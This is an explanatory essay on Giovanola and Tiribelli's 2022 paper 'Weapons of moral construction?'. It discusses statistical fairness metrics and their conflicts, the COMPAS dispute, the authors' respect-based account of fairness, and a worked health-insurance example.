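# Giovanola and Tiribelli's "Weapons of moral construction?" on fairness in algorithmic decision-making

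## What debate about fair algorithms does the paper answer?

*Weapons of moral construction?* (2022) is a philosophy paper by Benedetta Giovanola and Simona Tiribelli about what makes an algorithm fair. Its main claim is that researchers have mostly equated algorithmic fairness with the absence of bias and discrimination, but that fairness requires more. Giovanola and Tiribelli describe fairness as an ethical value with three components: fair equality of opportunity, an equal right to justification and fair equality of relationship. They derive all three from respect for people both as persons and as particular individuals.

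The journal *Ethics and Information Technology* accepted the paper on 5 January 2022 and published it online on 24 January. Giovanola and Tiribelli both worked at the University of Macerata in Italy. Giovanola was also affiliated with the philosophy department at Tufts University, and Tiribelli with the PathCheck Foundation's Institute for Technology and Global Health, in Massachusetts. The title plays on *Weapons of Math Destruction*, the 2016 book in which the mathematician Cathy O'Neil attacked opaque scoring systems, and which Giovanola and Tiribelli cite. In May, Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022) made a similar argument about healthcare algorithms in a companion paper, *Beyond bias and discrimination*. It reviews the existing literature at length, but its list of the components of fairness differs from the one in "Weapons of moral construction?".

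### Algorithmic decisions and where bias comes from

Algorithmic decision-making (ADM) is the use of algorithms, often trained on past data, to make or support decisions about people. For example, a bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan might give a developer its records of earlier borrowers, including which of them repaid. The developer runs a program that finds the features (income, job, address, debts) that went with repayment, and the resulting model scores each new applicant. The bank then lends to applicants who score above a cut-off it has chosen. Courts use similar tools to help decide on bail, and employers use them to sort job applications.

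An algorithm can discriminate without anyone intending it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of an employer who wants reliable staff and judges reliability by references from previous employers. If those employers marked women down for absences they forgave in men, a model trained on the references will reproduce that prejudice. Arrest records are a similarly flawed measure of crime, because they depend on where the police patrol as well as on who breaks the law.

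Better data would not remove the whole problem. Black Americans have lower incomes on average than white Americans. If past discrimination produced that gap, a lending model with perfectly accurate income data will still pass on the effects of that discrimination by scoring Black applicants lower on average.

Race and sex are the standard traits that define protected groups, meaning groups whose unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. Deleting these traits from the data does little to prevent discrimination, because other features can stand in for them. In a segregated city, postcode correlates strongly with race, so a model that uses postcodes may reject mostly the same people as one that uses race directly.

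Scholars disagree about what makes a feature a proxy for a protected trait. On one view, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the trait. Postcode is then not a proxy for race, since it also tracks wealth. On another view, the answer depends on why the correlation exists, and postcode is a proxy for race because housing discrimination helped create the link.

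Developers also use proxies in a different sense, as stand-ins for the thing they want to predict. In the companion paper Giovanola and Tiribelli cite a program that thousands of American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated a patient's need from past medical spending. Spending on Black patients had historically been lower, so the program favoured white patients over Black patients who were sicker. (The companion paper's term for the spread of old prejudices through training data is "automation bias". Elsewhere the term usually means people's over-reliance on automated advice, and the companion paper later uses it that way too.)

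*Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, a 2026 article, adds a complication that matters for Giovanola and Tiribelli's argument: statistical discrimination does not require hostile attitudes, false beliefs or miscalculation. An employer may find that some visible feature gives real information about future performance. So a model can be free of error and still put a group at a disadvantage, and "unbiased" need not mean "non-discriminatory".

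### Four measures of fairness

A fairness metric is a statistical condition that an algorithm's outputs must meet to count as fair. Two rates do most of the work. In the lending case, the true-positive rate is the share of applicants who would repay whom the bank approves. The false-positive rate is the share of applicants who would not repay whom the bank approves anyway. (The Stanford entry words the false-positive rate differently, dividing by everyone whom the model predicts to have the trait. The standard definition divides by everyone who in fact lacks it.) The four conditions that matter here are these:

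- Statistical parity, or demographic parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups.
- Equalised odds requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates across groups.
- Predictive parity requires a favourable prediction to be correct equally often in each group.
- Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment, whatever group they belong to.

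In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed "equal opportunity", a weaker version of equalised odds that compares only true-positive rates. The companion paper defines these terms loosely, using "equalised odds" for a condition that covers only false-positive rates.

Each condition has some appeal, but critics noticed early that each also has a drawback. Statistical parity ignores differences in people's actual prospects. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a model that equalises outcomes may have to prefer individuals from one group over those from another, which looks like unequal treatment.

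Individual fairness compares individuals rather than groups. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues formalized it in 2012. Their definition uses a distance *d(x, y)* to measure how much two people differ in ways relevant to the task, and requires that the model's treatment of *x* and *y* differ by no more than that distance. The moral difficulty lies in choosing *d*. *What Is Fairness?* (2022) describes equality as "always the result of a normative stipulation," because no two people are alike in every quality and someone has to decide which differences count.

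### Why the measures conflict

A small example shows the trouble with the group metrics. Two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In group A, 50 would repay, and in group B, 20 would. The bank's model is equally accurate in both groups, approving 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
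| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, would not repay | 10 | 16 |
| All approved | 50 | 32 |
| Share of approved who repay | 80% | 50% |

The model satisfies equalised odds exactly. It fails statistical parity because it approves 50 people in one group and 32 in the other. It also fails predictive parity because approved people in group A are likely to repay, while those in group B are no more likely to repay than to default.

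Suppose the bank tries to fix one of these. To reach statistical parity by lending more in group B, it must approve 50 people there, of whom at most 20 can repay. At least 30 of the group's 80 non-repayers then get loans, a false-positive rate of 37.5% or more, compared with 20% in group A. To reach predictive parity instead, the bank could keep its 16 loans to repayers in group B and cut its loans to non-repayers there from 16 to 4. Then 80% of approved applicants repay in both groups, but a non-repayer in group A is four times as likely to get a loan as one in group B.

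The pattern is general. Write *p* for the share of a group who would repay, its base rate. Among approved applicants, the odds of repayment are

(true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

In the example, the first factor is 80 ÷ 20 = 4 for both groups. Group A starts with repayment odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance of repayment. Group B starts at 1 to 4 and ends at 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance. So when base rates differ but error rates are equal, approved applicants in the two groups repay at different rates, unless the bank never approves anyone who would fail to repay.

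In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a broader result about three conditions for models that give each person a probability. The first is calibration within groups, which means that of the people in a group who score 0.7, for example, 70% should turn out positive. The second is that people who turn out positive have the same average score in every group, and the third is that people who turn out negative do too. A model can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

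To prove this, let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its positives and *y* the average score of its negatives. Calibration means a group's average score equals its base rate, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which gives *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If two groups share *x* and *y* but differ in *p*, the equation can hold for both only when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. Alexandra Chouldechova reached a closely related result in the same year.

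The dispute behind these proofs was about COMPAS, a program that many American states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses answers to a set of questions, and race is not among its inputs. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but in different ways. It falsely flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and it more often mislabeled white defendants as low risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally predictive for both groups. Both sides had their numbers right, but an imperfect tool could not pass both tests because recorded reoffending differed between the groups.

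In *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, Kong (2025) interprets the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe as a moral disagreement expressed in statistical terms. ProPublica thought that the burden of wrongful suspicion should fall equally, while Northpointe thought that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. The maxim that like cases should be treated alike cannot settle the dispute, because it doesn't specify whether two people are alike when they will behave the same way or when they have the same score. The stakes also depend on what officials do with the score. A false high score looks unjust if it leads to jail, but much less so if it leads to an offer of support services, even though the error rates are identical.

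Some critics concluded that the mathematics had taken on too large a role. Ben Green and Lily Hu objected in 2018 that calling a clash between statistics an impossibility of fairness mistakes a statistical measure of fairness for fairness itself. The doubt has since spread to the mainstream of the field. Narayanan (2025), who co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people".

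### The diagnosis, and whether it was accurate

The problem Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022) raise in *Weapons of moral construction?* comes before the choice of metric. They say the need for fairness in algorithmic decision-making is widely acknowledged, yet "the very concept of fairness has not been sufficiently explored so far". Researchers have instead treated fairness as the removal of bias and discrimination.

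In their companion paper on healthcare, Giovanola and Tiribelli argue that researchers equate fairness with non-discrimination and non-discrimination with the absence of bias, and that they think of discrimination almost entirely as a matter of who gets what. A footnote extends the point to ADM in general. They cite as evidence the field's main tools, such as "discrimination-aware data mining", which build anti-discrimination criteria into the model or correct the training data. They also cite a 2018 medical article by Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues, which sorts biases by source (model design, training data, and the model's interactions with clinicians and with patients) and then offers equal patient outcomes, equal accuracy and equal allocation of resources as three distributive options. These options can conflict, much as the metrics do in the loan example, and they give a hospital no basis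 for choosing among them.

Tiribelli (2023) warns, in a summary of the companion paper *Beyond Bias and Discrimination*, that unclarified values can become mere labels, which leaves room for "ethics washing", the use of ethical language as cover.

The second equation in the diagnosis is easier to dispute than the first, and it can be rejected separately. A person can hold that fairness is non-discrimination without thinking that clean data would achieve it. Kong accepts that fairness is non-discrimination, but means by discrimination the lasting social arrangements that keep some groups below others, and treats debiasing as fairness only in a weak sense. Practitioner guidance can also be richer than the diagnosis suggests. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) puts non-discrimination and equality at the core of fairness, and bases both on equal moral status and a right to equal respect.

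Several independent sources roughly agree with Giovanola and Tiribelli's diagnosis of the field in January 2022. Two years before their paper, *On Consequentialism and Fairness* complained that most of the technical research went ahead without any nuanced discussion of ethical foundations. Four months after it, *What Is Fairness?* began by observing that work on machine learning rarely discusses what fairness is. The later Stanford entry is blunter, finding "a hole at its very center" in a literature whose authors do not make clear what they take fairness to require.

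But philosophical work on fair algorithms already existed, some of it four years old. In 2018 Reuben Binns applied egalitarian political philosophy to machine learning, drawing on ideas of equal treatment as well as equal distribution. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018), a survey of fair classifiers, set out John Rawls's principles of justice. Rawls's fair equality of opportunity, which became the first of Giovanola and Tiribelli's three components, had even been turned into an engineering method. *RAWLSNET* (2021) alters Bayesian networks, a type of probabilistic model, so that people of similar talent and ambition have the same chance of a good position whatever their background. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) contains an argument that a statistically fair system can still be unjust because it can infringe basic rights.

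Giovanola and Tiribelli knew part of this literature. They cite Binns; Pak-Hang Wong, who treats the choice between metrics as a political question; Abeba Birhane, who defends a relational ethics of algorithms; and Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Luciano Floridi, who study trade-offs in mortgage lending. It is a little awkward to cite this work and then report that the concept is underexplored, and the claim depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". By October 2022, *From fair predictions to just decisions?* could state that earlier work had "extensively explored the moral foundations" of the prominent definitions.

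That verdict and the paper's can both be partly right, because in much of the philosophical work, philosophers started with a metric condition, such as equal true-positive rates, and looked for a theory of justice to support it. Giovanola and Tiribelli want to establish what fairness is before anyone picks a condition. Their diagnosis fits most of the technical literature of the time, but it is too strong as a description of the whole debate. Binns and Birhane are the clearest exceptions.

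The part about distribution has held up best. In 2025 Kong found that most papers seeking a moral basis for fair machine learning still relied on distributive equality, especially equality of opportunity. The alternative, relational egalitarianism, holds that equality is about how people relate to one another, and Elizabeth Anderson's 1999 article *What Is the Point of Equality?* is its usual starting point. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) covered relational egalitarianism two months before Giovanola and Tiribelli's paper appeared, and concluded that its proponents had no comparably rigorous theory of fairness.

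## What do the authors mean by fairness, and how do they argue for it?

Giovanola and Tiribelli begin with what people owe one another, and turn to algorithms only afterwards. The argument of *Weapons of moral construction?* has five steps:

1. Discrimination is wrong when it fails to respect someone's standing as a person.
2. Fairness requires more than the absence of wrongful discrimination.
3. Fairness has a distributive dimension (who gets which benefits, burdens and opportunities) and a socio-relational dimension (whether people stand to one another as equals).
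4. Fairness has three components: fair equality of opportunity, an equal right to justification, and fair equality of relationship.
5. These components rest on respect for people both as persons and as particular individuals.

In their companion paper on healthcare, Giovanola and Tiribelli give detailed reasons for all of these steps except the fourth, for which they list different components.

### Discrimination as disrespect

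In the companion paper, Giovanola and Tiribelli draw on the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson to explain why discrimination is wrong. He locates the wrong in "the absence of appropriate responsiveness to someone's standing as a person". An act can show this disrespect through the reasons behind it or through its consequences. Including consequences matters for algorithms, because a program cannot feel contempt for anyone. Unequal treatment is not always wrong. In an example the companion paper takes from Jeremy Waldron, a fire brigade can hire the fittest applicants without denying that those it rejects are equal to everyone else.

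The respect at issue is what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect in 1977. He distinguished it from appraisal respect, which is a good opinion of someone's character. Everyone has the same claim to recognition respect, whatever their character, so a judge who has a low opinion of a defendant still owes that defendant a proper hearing.

On this account, discrimination damages fairness by stopping people from recognising one another as equals and by making unfair distributions look legitimate, sometimes to the point that they become structural. However, this shows only that discrimination leads to unfairness. Step 2 requires a case of unfairness without discrimination, and the companion paper's main candidate comes from a dispute about luck.

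Luck egalitarians hold that people should bear the consequences of their choices, but not of bad luck they could do nothing about. On a strict version of this view, other citizens owe no help to a driver who skips insurance and then breaks a leg in a crash, because the driver chose the risk. Elizabeth Anderson, Samuel Scheffler and Jonathan Wolff objected that abandoning such people is deeply disrespectful and marks them out as less valuable citizens. So a distribution can follow a consistent rule about luck and choice and still be unfair because of the relations it creates between people. Giovanola and Tiribelli use this objection to introduce the socio-relational dimension of fairness.

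Step 2 needs a case that is unfair without being discriminatory, and the example doesn't quite fit, because Giovanola and Tiribelli also say that abandoning the driver would be discriminatory. The right to justification gives a better example. Suppose a manager changes everyone's shifts each week and refuses to tell anyone why. The manager treats all the staff alike, so nobody suffers discrimination, but they can all reasonably complain that the treatment is unfair.

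### The three components

Fair equality of opportunity comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Formal equality of opportunity means only that no rule bars anyone from applying. Rawls asked for equal prospects, whatever their background, for people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it. In symbols,

P(success | talent, willingness, class of birth) = P(success | talent, willingness).

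Two teenagers may be equally gifted at science and equally keen to become doctors, but only one goes to a school that teaches chemistry. A medical school that admits whoever has the best exam results applies the same rule to both, but they have not had the same chance. In *Giustizia sociale*, an Italian essay on social justice, Giovanola (2023) stresses that the principle doesn't promise everyone an equal probability of success, because prospects may still vary with talent.

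Rawls meant the principle for the basic structure of society, which the Prindle Institute (2026) summarises as the constitution, the courts, property, the economy and the family. A person's career chances depend on schools, parents and employers together, so it is unclear whether a single hiring program can satisfy or violate the principle. Giovanola and Tiribelli could reply that some programs have the reach of an institution, as the American hospital program did, but that reply is less convincing for one firm's CV filter.

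The equal right to justification comes from the political philosopher Rainer Forst, who demands that no "relations should exist that cannot be adequately justified towards those involved". The manager with the changing shifts may have an excellent reason, such as unpredictable deliveries, but refusing to give it treats the staff as people who have no right to an answer. Forst also sees this as a question of power, of who decides what. The right is reciprocal, so anyone who demands reasons must be ready to offer them too.

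Fair equality of relationship has no such familiar source. Giovanola and Tiribelli name it in the abstract of *Weapons of moral construction?* without defining it there, and it doesn't appear in the companion paper. The phrase echoes Rawls's "fair equality of opportunity", but philosophers have tied equality to relationships in importantly different ways.

One way is to treat relationships as resources. In *Justice as Fairness and Relational Resources*, Cordelli points out that friends may give someone advice before a job interview, or trust that person enough to join a risky business. In another article, Cordelli argues that fair equality of opportunity should govern the part of the social structure that produces and distributes friendship. If so, a relationship principle of this sort is Rawls's principle applied to a new good, and no separate component is needed. Treating relationships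 as resources is also difficult in practice, because the goods include love, companionship and trust, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Relationship Goods*, and no government can hand those out as it hands out income.

Anderson's relational equality concerns hierarchy instead. It requires that a cleaner be able to disagree with a supervisor without fear, however many friends either of them has. In *Relational Egalitarianism and Emergent Social Inequalities*, Threet uses the confusingly similar name "fair relational equality" for a compromise. Inequalities of status can grow out of many harmless private choices, and Threet thinks liberals may have to tolerate some of these inequalities to protect personal freedom. None of these ideas can replace Giovanola and Tiribelli's own definition. Cordelli's approach would focus on who gains useful contacts, and Anderson's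 on who gains power over whom.

### Equal respect, and something more

In *Equità e decisioni algoritmiche*, an Italian paper on algorithmic fairness, Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022) describe their account as going beyond equal respect to include respect for particular individuals. Much egalitarian writing, including *AI Fairness in Practice*, goes no further than the equal concern and respect that Ronald Dworkin made famous.

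The contrast is clearest with the political philosopher Ian Carter's idea of opacity respect, which the companion paper introduces in a footnote. People differ in how well they reason and plan. If equal status depended on those abilities, better reasoners would seem to deserve a higher status. Carter answers that we should treat each person as opaque, without looking inside to assess their merits or faults. A polling clerk does this by giving a ballot to every registered voter without asking how well they understand the election.

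Robert Noggle thinks this general kind of respect leaves something out. In the 1999 article *Kantian Respect and Particular Persons*, which the companion paper quotes at length, Noggle writes that "a person is much more than a mere instance of rational agency". Each person also has a particular life and psychology, with their own attachments and goals. Giovanola and Tiribelli connect this with what Bernard Williams called ground projects, the commitments that give a person's life its meaning. If two patients have the same hand injury and one is a violinist, a surgeon who treats them as interchangeable overlooks the violinist's commitment to music.

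These ideas seem to conflict, since Noggle tells people to look closely at others and Carter tells them not to, but they are easier to reconcile than they seem. For Giovanola, respecting particular individuals means recognising what has value for them, including their ties to others. This is still recognition, so it doesn't require anyone to admire the violinist or rank the violin above other hobbies. An official can ask what matters to a person without judging how good that person is.

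In practice, one inquiry may answer both questions. A benefits office that asks a claimant about missed appointments may usefully learn that the claimant looks after a sick parent, but it may also end up judging whether the claimant is to blame. Fair equality of opportunity raises a related problem, because selecting people by talent means assessing them. Respect for persons as persons can't forbid all assessment, and the companion paper doesn't specify which kinds it does forbid.

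### Two papers, two lists

The two papers agree about the dimensions of fairness and the kinds of respect behind it, but not about its components.

| Component | *Weapons of moral construction?* | Companion paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fair equality of opportunity | Yes | Yes |
| Rawls's difference principle | No | Yes |
| Equal right to justification | Yes | Yes |
| Fair equality of relationship | Yes | No |

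This isn't good evidence that the authors changed their minds. The companion paper came out later, but its journal received the manuscript in August 2021, more than four months before *Weapons of moral construction?* was accepted. The companion paper's subject may explain some of the difference, since hospitals ration scarce care and a principle about the worst off is clearly useful there.

The effect on the theory is still considerable. Rawls's difference principle requires social and economic inequalities to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Suppose a country can choose among three arrangements. Under the first, everyone earns 20. Under the second, the worst off earn 24 and the best off 60. Under the third, the worst off earn 21 and the best off 90. By Rawls's principle, the country should choose the second, because the worst off earn the most under it. In the companion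 paper, Giovanola and Tiribelli word the principle more weakly, requiring only that the overall scheme not discriminate against the worst off. The third arrangement might also meet that requirement.

Fair equality of opportunity gives no basis for choosing among these arrangements, because it governs who has a chance at the higher incomes, not how large the income gap should be. Someone with few marketable talents gets little from it. Giovanola and Tiribelli say in the companion paper that it must be combined with the difference principle so that people can make real use of their chances. By their own argument, the list in *Weapons of moral construction?* is incomplete without that principle.

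The right to justification might fill the gap. The worst off could demand a justification for the third arrangement, which would be hard to give while the second was available. But then the difference principle follows from the right to justification, and the companion paper did not need to list the principle separately.

*Weapons of moral construction?* gives relationships a larger place. In the 2023 essay, Giovanola ties fair distribution and relations of equality to respect for persons as persons, and ties civic friendship and social solidarity to respect for particular individuals. A relationship component could give the second kind of respect a clearer role of its own, though the paper's abstract doesn't make this link.

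### Does respect lead to exactly these components?

Respect for persons does not settle which principles of fairness to adopt. Giovanola and Tiribelli drew two lists of principles from the same two kinds of respect, which is good evidence of this. Respect can rule out some principles, as the example of the uninsured driver shows, but it is less helpful in choosing among the rest. Someone might hold that equal respect requires everyone to have enough, and that equal prospects for the equally talented matter less. The idea of standing as a person does not settle whether they are right.

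The step from respect to relationships is more secure. Humphries (2021) argues that recognition respect consists mainly in standing in certain social and structural relations, rather than in how other people see someone. An employer may feel nothing but warmth for a servant and still be able to dismiss him on a whim. On Humphries's view, the warmth doesn't make up for the servant's position. If Humphries is right, the socio-relational dimension of fairness follows almost directly from respect.

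It is then less clear that distribution is a separate dimension. Anderson's approach "derives distributive principles from a conception of just social relations", according to a passage quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 137*. Giovanola instead calls the distributive and relational dimensions complementary, which seems the better view. The teenager whose school taught no chemistry has lost a career in medicine, and she has a complaint about that even if everyone always treats her as an equal.

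The role of respect for particular individuals is less clear. At one point in the companion paper, Giovanola and Tiribelli derive the three components from equal respect alone, and use respect for particular individuals to explain why applying them will differ from person to person. A page later they say that all three components rest on both kinds of respect, and the abstract of *Weapons of moral construction?* says the same. The first account is easier to defend. The violinist's devotion to music is a good reason to apply a principle with care, but it is hard to see how it could be the source of fair equality of opportunity.

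### Fairness or justice?

Giovanola's later work raises another objection. *Giustizia sociale* presents the same two dimensions and the same two kinds of respect as an account of social justice. *Theories of Justice, Respect, and Fraternity* (Giovanola 2025) also relies on both kinds of respect, and grounds them in fraternity. If these premises yield a theory of social justice, it is unclear what makes them a theory of fairness.

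Other writers distinguish fairness from justice. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* classes fairness concerns as a subset of justice concerns, and *From fair predictions to just decisions?* defines each separately. Clinton Castro, in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, uses a narrow principle on which fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Other considerations can outweigh fairness in this sense. If two patients have equally strong claims to a single kidney, throwing it away would be fair, because it would leave their claims equally unsatisfied, but it would be wrong. It is useful to be able to say that a choice is fair but wrong, or that an army drew lots fairly to decide whom to send to an unjust war, and a broad account of fairness makes this harder.

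However, the account is not quite a theory of justice as a whole, because neither list of the components of fairness includes equal basic liberties. Rawls gave these liberties first place, and Giovanola includes them when setting out Rawls's principles of justice.

The right to justification carries the greater risk of making fairness too broad. A restaurant that carelessly poisons a customer can't justify this to the customer, but "unfair" is the wrong word for it. If every act that someone can't justify counts as unfair, fairness covers nearly all of morality. Giovanola and Tiribelli can avoid this by treating it as a right to ask for reasons and contest them, rather than as a test that every act must pass. Their companion paper describes people as subjects who offer and demand justification, which fits that narrower reading.

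Their best reply to the wider objection is that fairness involves more than comparing people. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* bases fairness on two ideas, equality and giving each person their due. A parent who sets the same early curfew for two children of the same age treats them equally, but the children can still call it unfair if all their friends are allowed out.

The link between fairness and attention to the particular case is even older. Aristotle's *epieikeia*, which Giovanola translates with the Italian word for fairness, is the application of a general law to a specific case. *FanFAIR* gives a modern example, in which it may be fair not to use an accurate diagnostic model on a patient whose characteristics are poorly represented in the training data. In *Fairness and close personal relationships*, Newey (2022) argues that personal ties also play an important part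 in judgments about what is fair. So respect for particular individuals, which seems to be the account's boldest extension of fairness, may belong to the concept more naturally than critics allow. This reply does less to support fair equality of relationship, at least if that concerns access to friendship, because someone can be lonely without anyone having been unfair.

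## What would this idea of fairness require of a real system?

In *Weapons of moral construction?*, Giovanola and Tiribelli conclude that each of their three components of fairness profoundly affects the criteria ADM should meet. In a companion paper, they work out criteria for healthcare based on a slightly different list of components. Most of those criteria would also make sense for a bank or an employer.

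### From principles to criteria

Developers often delete data on race, sex and age, but Giovanola and Tiribelli want healthcare systems to have it because it can show who may need extra help. They call that help "compensatory tools", meaning additional health measures, support or facilities that offset a social disadvantage. They would still use auditing programs to look for harmful bias, but those programs only adjust the model, and a patient's disadvantage may lie outside it.

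Giovanola and Tiribelli think a system should give this kind of help only if the person asks for it, a condition they call the "explicitly" clause. Their example is an elderly woman who wants to join a health programme that takes applications only online. She may need help, or she may be comfortable using a computer. A system that ignores her age could miss her need, but treating every elderly person as vulnerable could insult her. The paper is inconsistent about this condition, because it also allows a system to offer help when the system has "properly recognised" a need.

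The right to justification also means that every patient should learn what profile the system has given them and why, including the information that went into it and the correlations that produced it. They could then correct the profile or contest the decision. Giovanola and Tiribelli don't demand full transparency, and they think designers can meet these requirements without giving away a company's intellectual property.

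They also ask policymakers to decide whether an algorithm is the best option, to provide structures and assistance for patients who contest a result, and to prohibit a system when nobody can meet a patient's request for justification. The ban is the most demanding criterion because it would apply to an opaque model no matter how accurate it was.

### The smoker's insurance

The companion paper uses American health insurance to illustrate the limits of "neutral" data. An insurer removes sensitive traits from its model but keeps smoking, which predicts medical costs. The model treats a smoker as someone who will run up higher bills by choice, has no financial need, and is less likely to recover if she falls ill. She may pay more for insurance or end up at the bottom of the waiting list for a subsidised programme. But smoking is especially common among Americans who live in harsh conditions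 and already struggle to get care, so the model makes an existing disadvantage worse.

Giovanola and Tiribelli leave the case there. The figures and the application of each component that follow are not theirs.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 poor people, of whom 300 smoke, and 1,000 better-off people, of whom 100 smoke. Smokers in both groups cost $600 a year more to treat, and the insurer charges them exactly that much extra. An auditor who checked the accuracy of the cost predictions would find nothing wrong. If the auditor then checked for statistical parity by income, they would find that 30% of the poor group pay the surcharge, compared with 10% of the better-off group, but they could miss this gap if they compared people only by race and sex.

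A bias check could catch one of the model's other mistakes. The assumption that the smoker has no financial need is often false, and an auditor with income data could show this. But the idea that she deserves less help because she chose to smoke is a moral judgement, which better data on costs can't correct.

Fair equality of opportunity depends on how a smoker's background has affected her chances. If children who grow up poor are more likely to start smoking, the surcharge adds a financial disadvantage in adulthood to the one they grew up with. The insurer could offset some of this by paying for treatment to help her quit.

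Only the companion paper includes the difference principle, which requires comparing whole schemes. The insurer could drop the surcharge and divide the $240,000 cost of smoking equally among all 2,000 customers.

| Extra payment per person | Smokers pay | Everyone shares |
|---|---|---|
| Poor smokers (300) | $600 | $120 |
| Poor non-smokers (700) | $0 | $120 |
| Better-off smokers (100) | $600 | $120 |
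| Better-off non-smokers (900) | $0 | $120 |

Sharing the cost saves poor people as a group $60,000 a year, but most of them don't smoke, and each poor non-smoker pays $120 more. So the principle supports sharing if the worst off are poor people as a group, or poor smokers. It is much less clear what the principle supports if we compare one poor person with another.

With a right to justification, the smoker could find out that the model had classified her as financially secure, and send in her payslips to contest this. If she started smoking at 14, she could also dispute that she smokes by choice. Her non-smoking neighbour would have the same right, and under the shared scheme he could ask why he should pay for her habit.

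Fair equality of relationship, from *Weapons of moral construction?*, presumably applies more to the waiting list than to the price. If it is about hierarchy, as Anderson's view is, then a programme that ranks smokers last on the grounds that they deserve less treats them as lesser citizens, and a cheaper premium would not correct that. Strict luck egalitarians treat the uninsured driver in much the same way.

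### Measurement and conflict

An engineer could reasonably object that none of this provides a test. A regulator can calculate whether a bank satisfies equalised odds, but has no comparable measure of whether an insurer has compensated the disadvantaged. The insurance example also shows that the components of fairness can conflict. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* at least gives a method for building theories of distributive justice into the decision process.

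One reply is that a number can hide a moral choice. *FanFAIR* is a tool for scoring data sets, but its designers insist that the scores can't replace human choices, and they quote David Robinson's warning that "Quantification can act as a moral anesthetic." Another reply is that measurement can come after the moral argument. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose that developers state a system's goal and then publish a measure of how far the system achieves it. For example, an insurer could commit to ensuring that nobody goes without care because they are poor, and then count the people who do.

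*Am I Being Treated Fairly?* (2025) shifts attention to the person affected, who needs information about the decision and a way to seek effective redress. A regulator could measure this too, by counting how many customers saw their profile, how many disputed it and how many won.

These replies deal with measurement better than with conflict between principles. The companion paper does begin to rank them. The difference principle applies once fair equality of opportunity is in place, as it does for Rawls, and the proposed ban effectively rules out any system that violates the right to justification. But the ban can harm the people the difference principle protects. Suppose an opaque model detects cancer earlier than doctors can, and poor patients benefit most because they rarely see a specialist. If nobody can give those patients the reasons for its results, policymakers would have to prohibit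 it. Giovanola and Tiribelli could answer that the model's record is justification enough, but then the right to justification requires much less than they suggest.

### Group patterns and particular people

A predictive model compares a person with others who resemble them, so it may be unable to treat anyone as a particular individual. Sabera (2025) makes this objection to COMPAS and similar tools in *Beyond "Fairness"*. Sabera argues that courts that lengthen a sentence because of a risk score punish people for something other than their own actions, and that making the score more accurate or less biased does not change this.

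Sabera relies on Eidelson, whose account of disrespect Giovanola and Tiribelli also use. Eidelson sets two conditions for treating someone as an individual. Others must recognise that the person's past decisions were that person's own, and that the person can reflect and choose differently in future. The conditions allow statistical evidence if it concerns the person's own choices and leaves room for new ones. They require only reasonable efforts to gather evidence about the individual.

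By this standard, smoking is a better factor for the insurer to use than some others, because it is something the customer does. The insurer would come closer to meeting the second condition if it ended the surcharge when she quit. But Sabera doubts that anyone can separate what people control from what they don't, and the same doubt applies to smoking. The philosopher Renee Jorgensen would allow predictions in criminal law under certain conditions, including that the person controls the predictive factor. Sabera points out that COMPAS includes questions about a defendant's associates and how often the defendant feels discouraged. These seem to be personal matters, but someone from a poor area with bad schools is more likely to have friends with arrest records.

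More detail won't solve the problem, because "women of 50 who gave up smoking two years ago" still describes a group. The companion paper instead proposes letting patients help shape their own profiles. That seems adequate for insurance, where the customer can correct the record and get a refund. It is much less convincing for prison, since a defendant's comments on a risk score can't make it fair to lengthen a sentence for crimes nobody has committed. Sabera would keep algorithmic predictions out of punishment and policing, and use algorithms only to look for the causes of crime.

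### The cost in personal data

The more an insurer tries to treat a smoker as a particular individual, the more it may want to know about her income, her family and her state of mind. Giovanola and Tiribelli call on researchers to add health issues such as mental illness to the list of sensitive attributes. Collecting such information is hard to reconcile with privacy, or with opacity respect, Carter's idea that we should not look inside people to assess them.

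However, companies can still use proxies to profile people who withhold their data. In *Oltre la privacy informazionale*, an Italian paper on profiling, Tiribelli therefore considers protecting personal information fundamental but insufficient. If the insurer will guess that a customer is poor anyway, the customer may be better off seeing the guess and correcting it.

The companion paper also gives patients some control over what they reveal. The "explicitly" clause lets them decide whether to ask for help, and Giovanola and Tiribelli suggest interviews that the system can't use for profiling. For example, a nurse could ask a patient what she needs and keep the answers out of the model. This is probably the best way to combine the two kinds of respect, but the people who most need help may be the least willing to ask for it. The companion paper describes patients who leave information out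 because doctors have exploited people like them.

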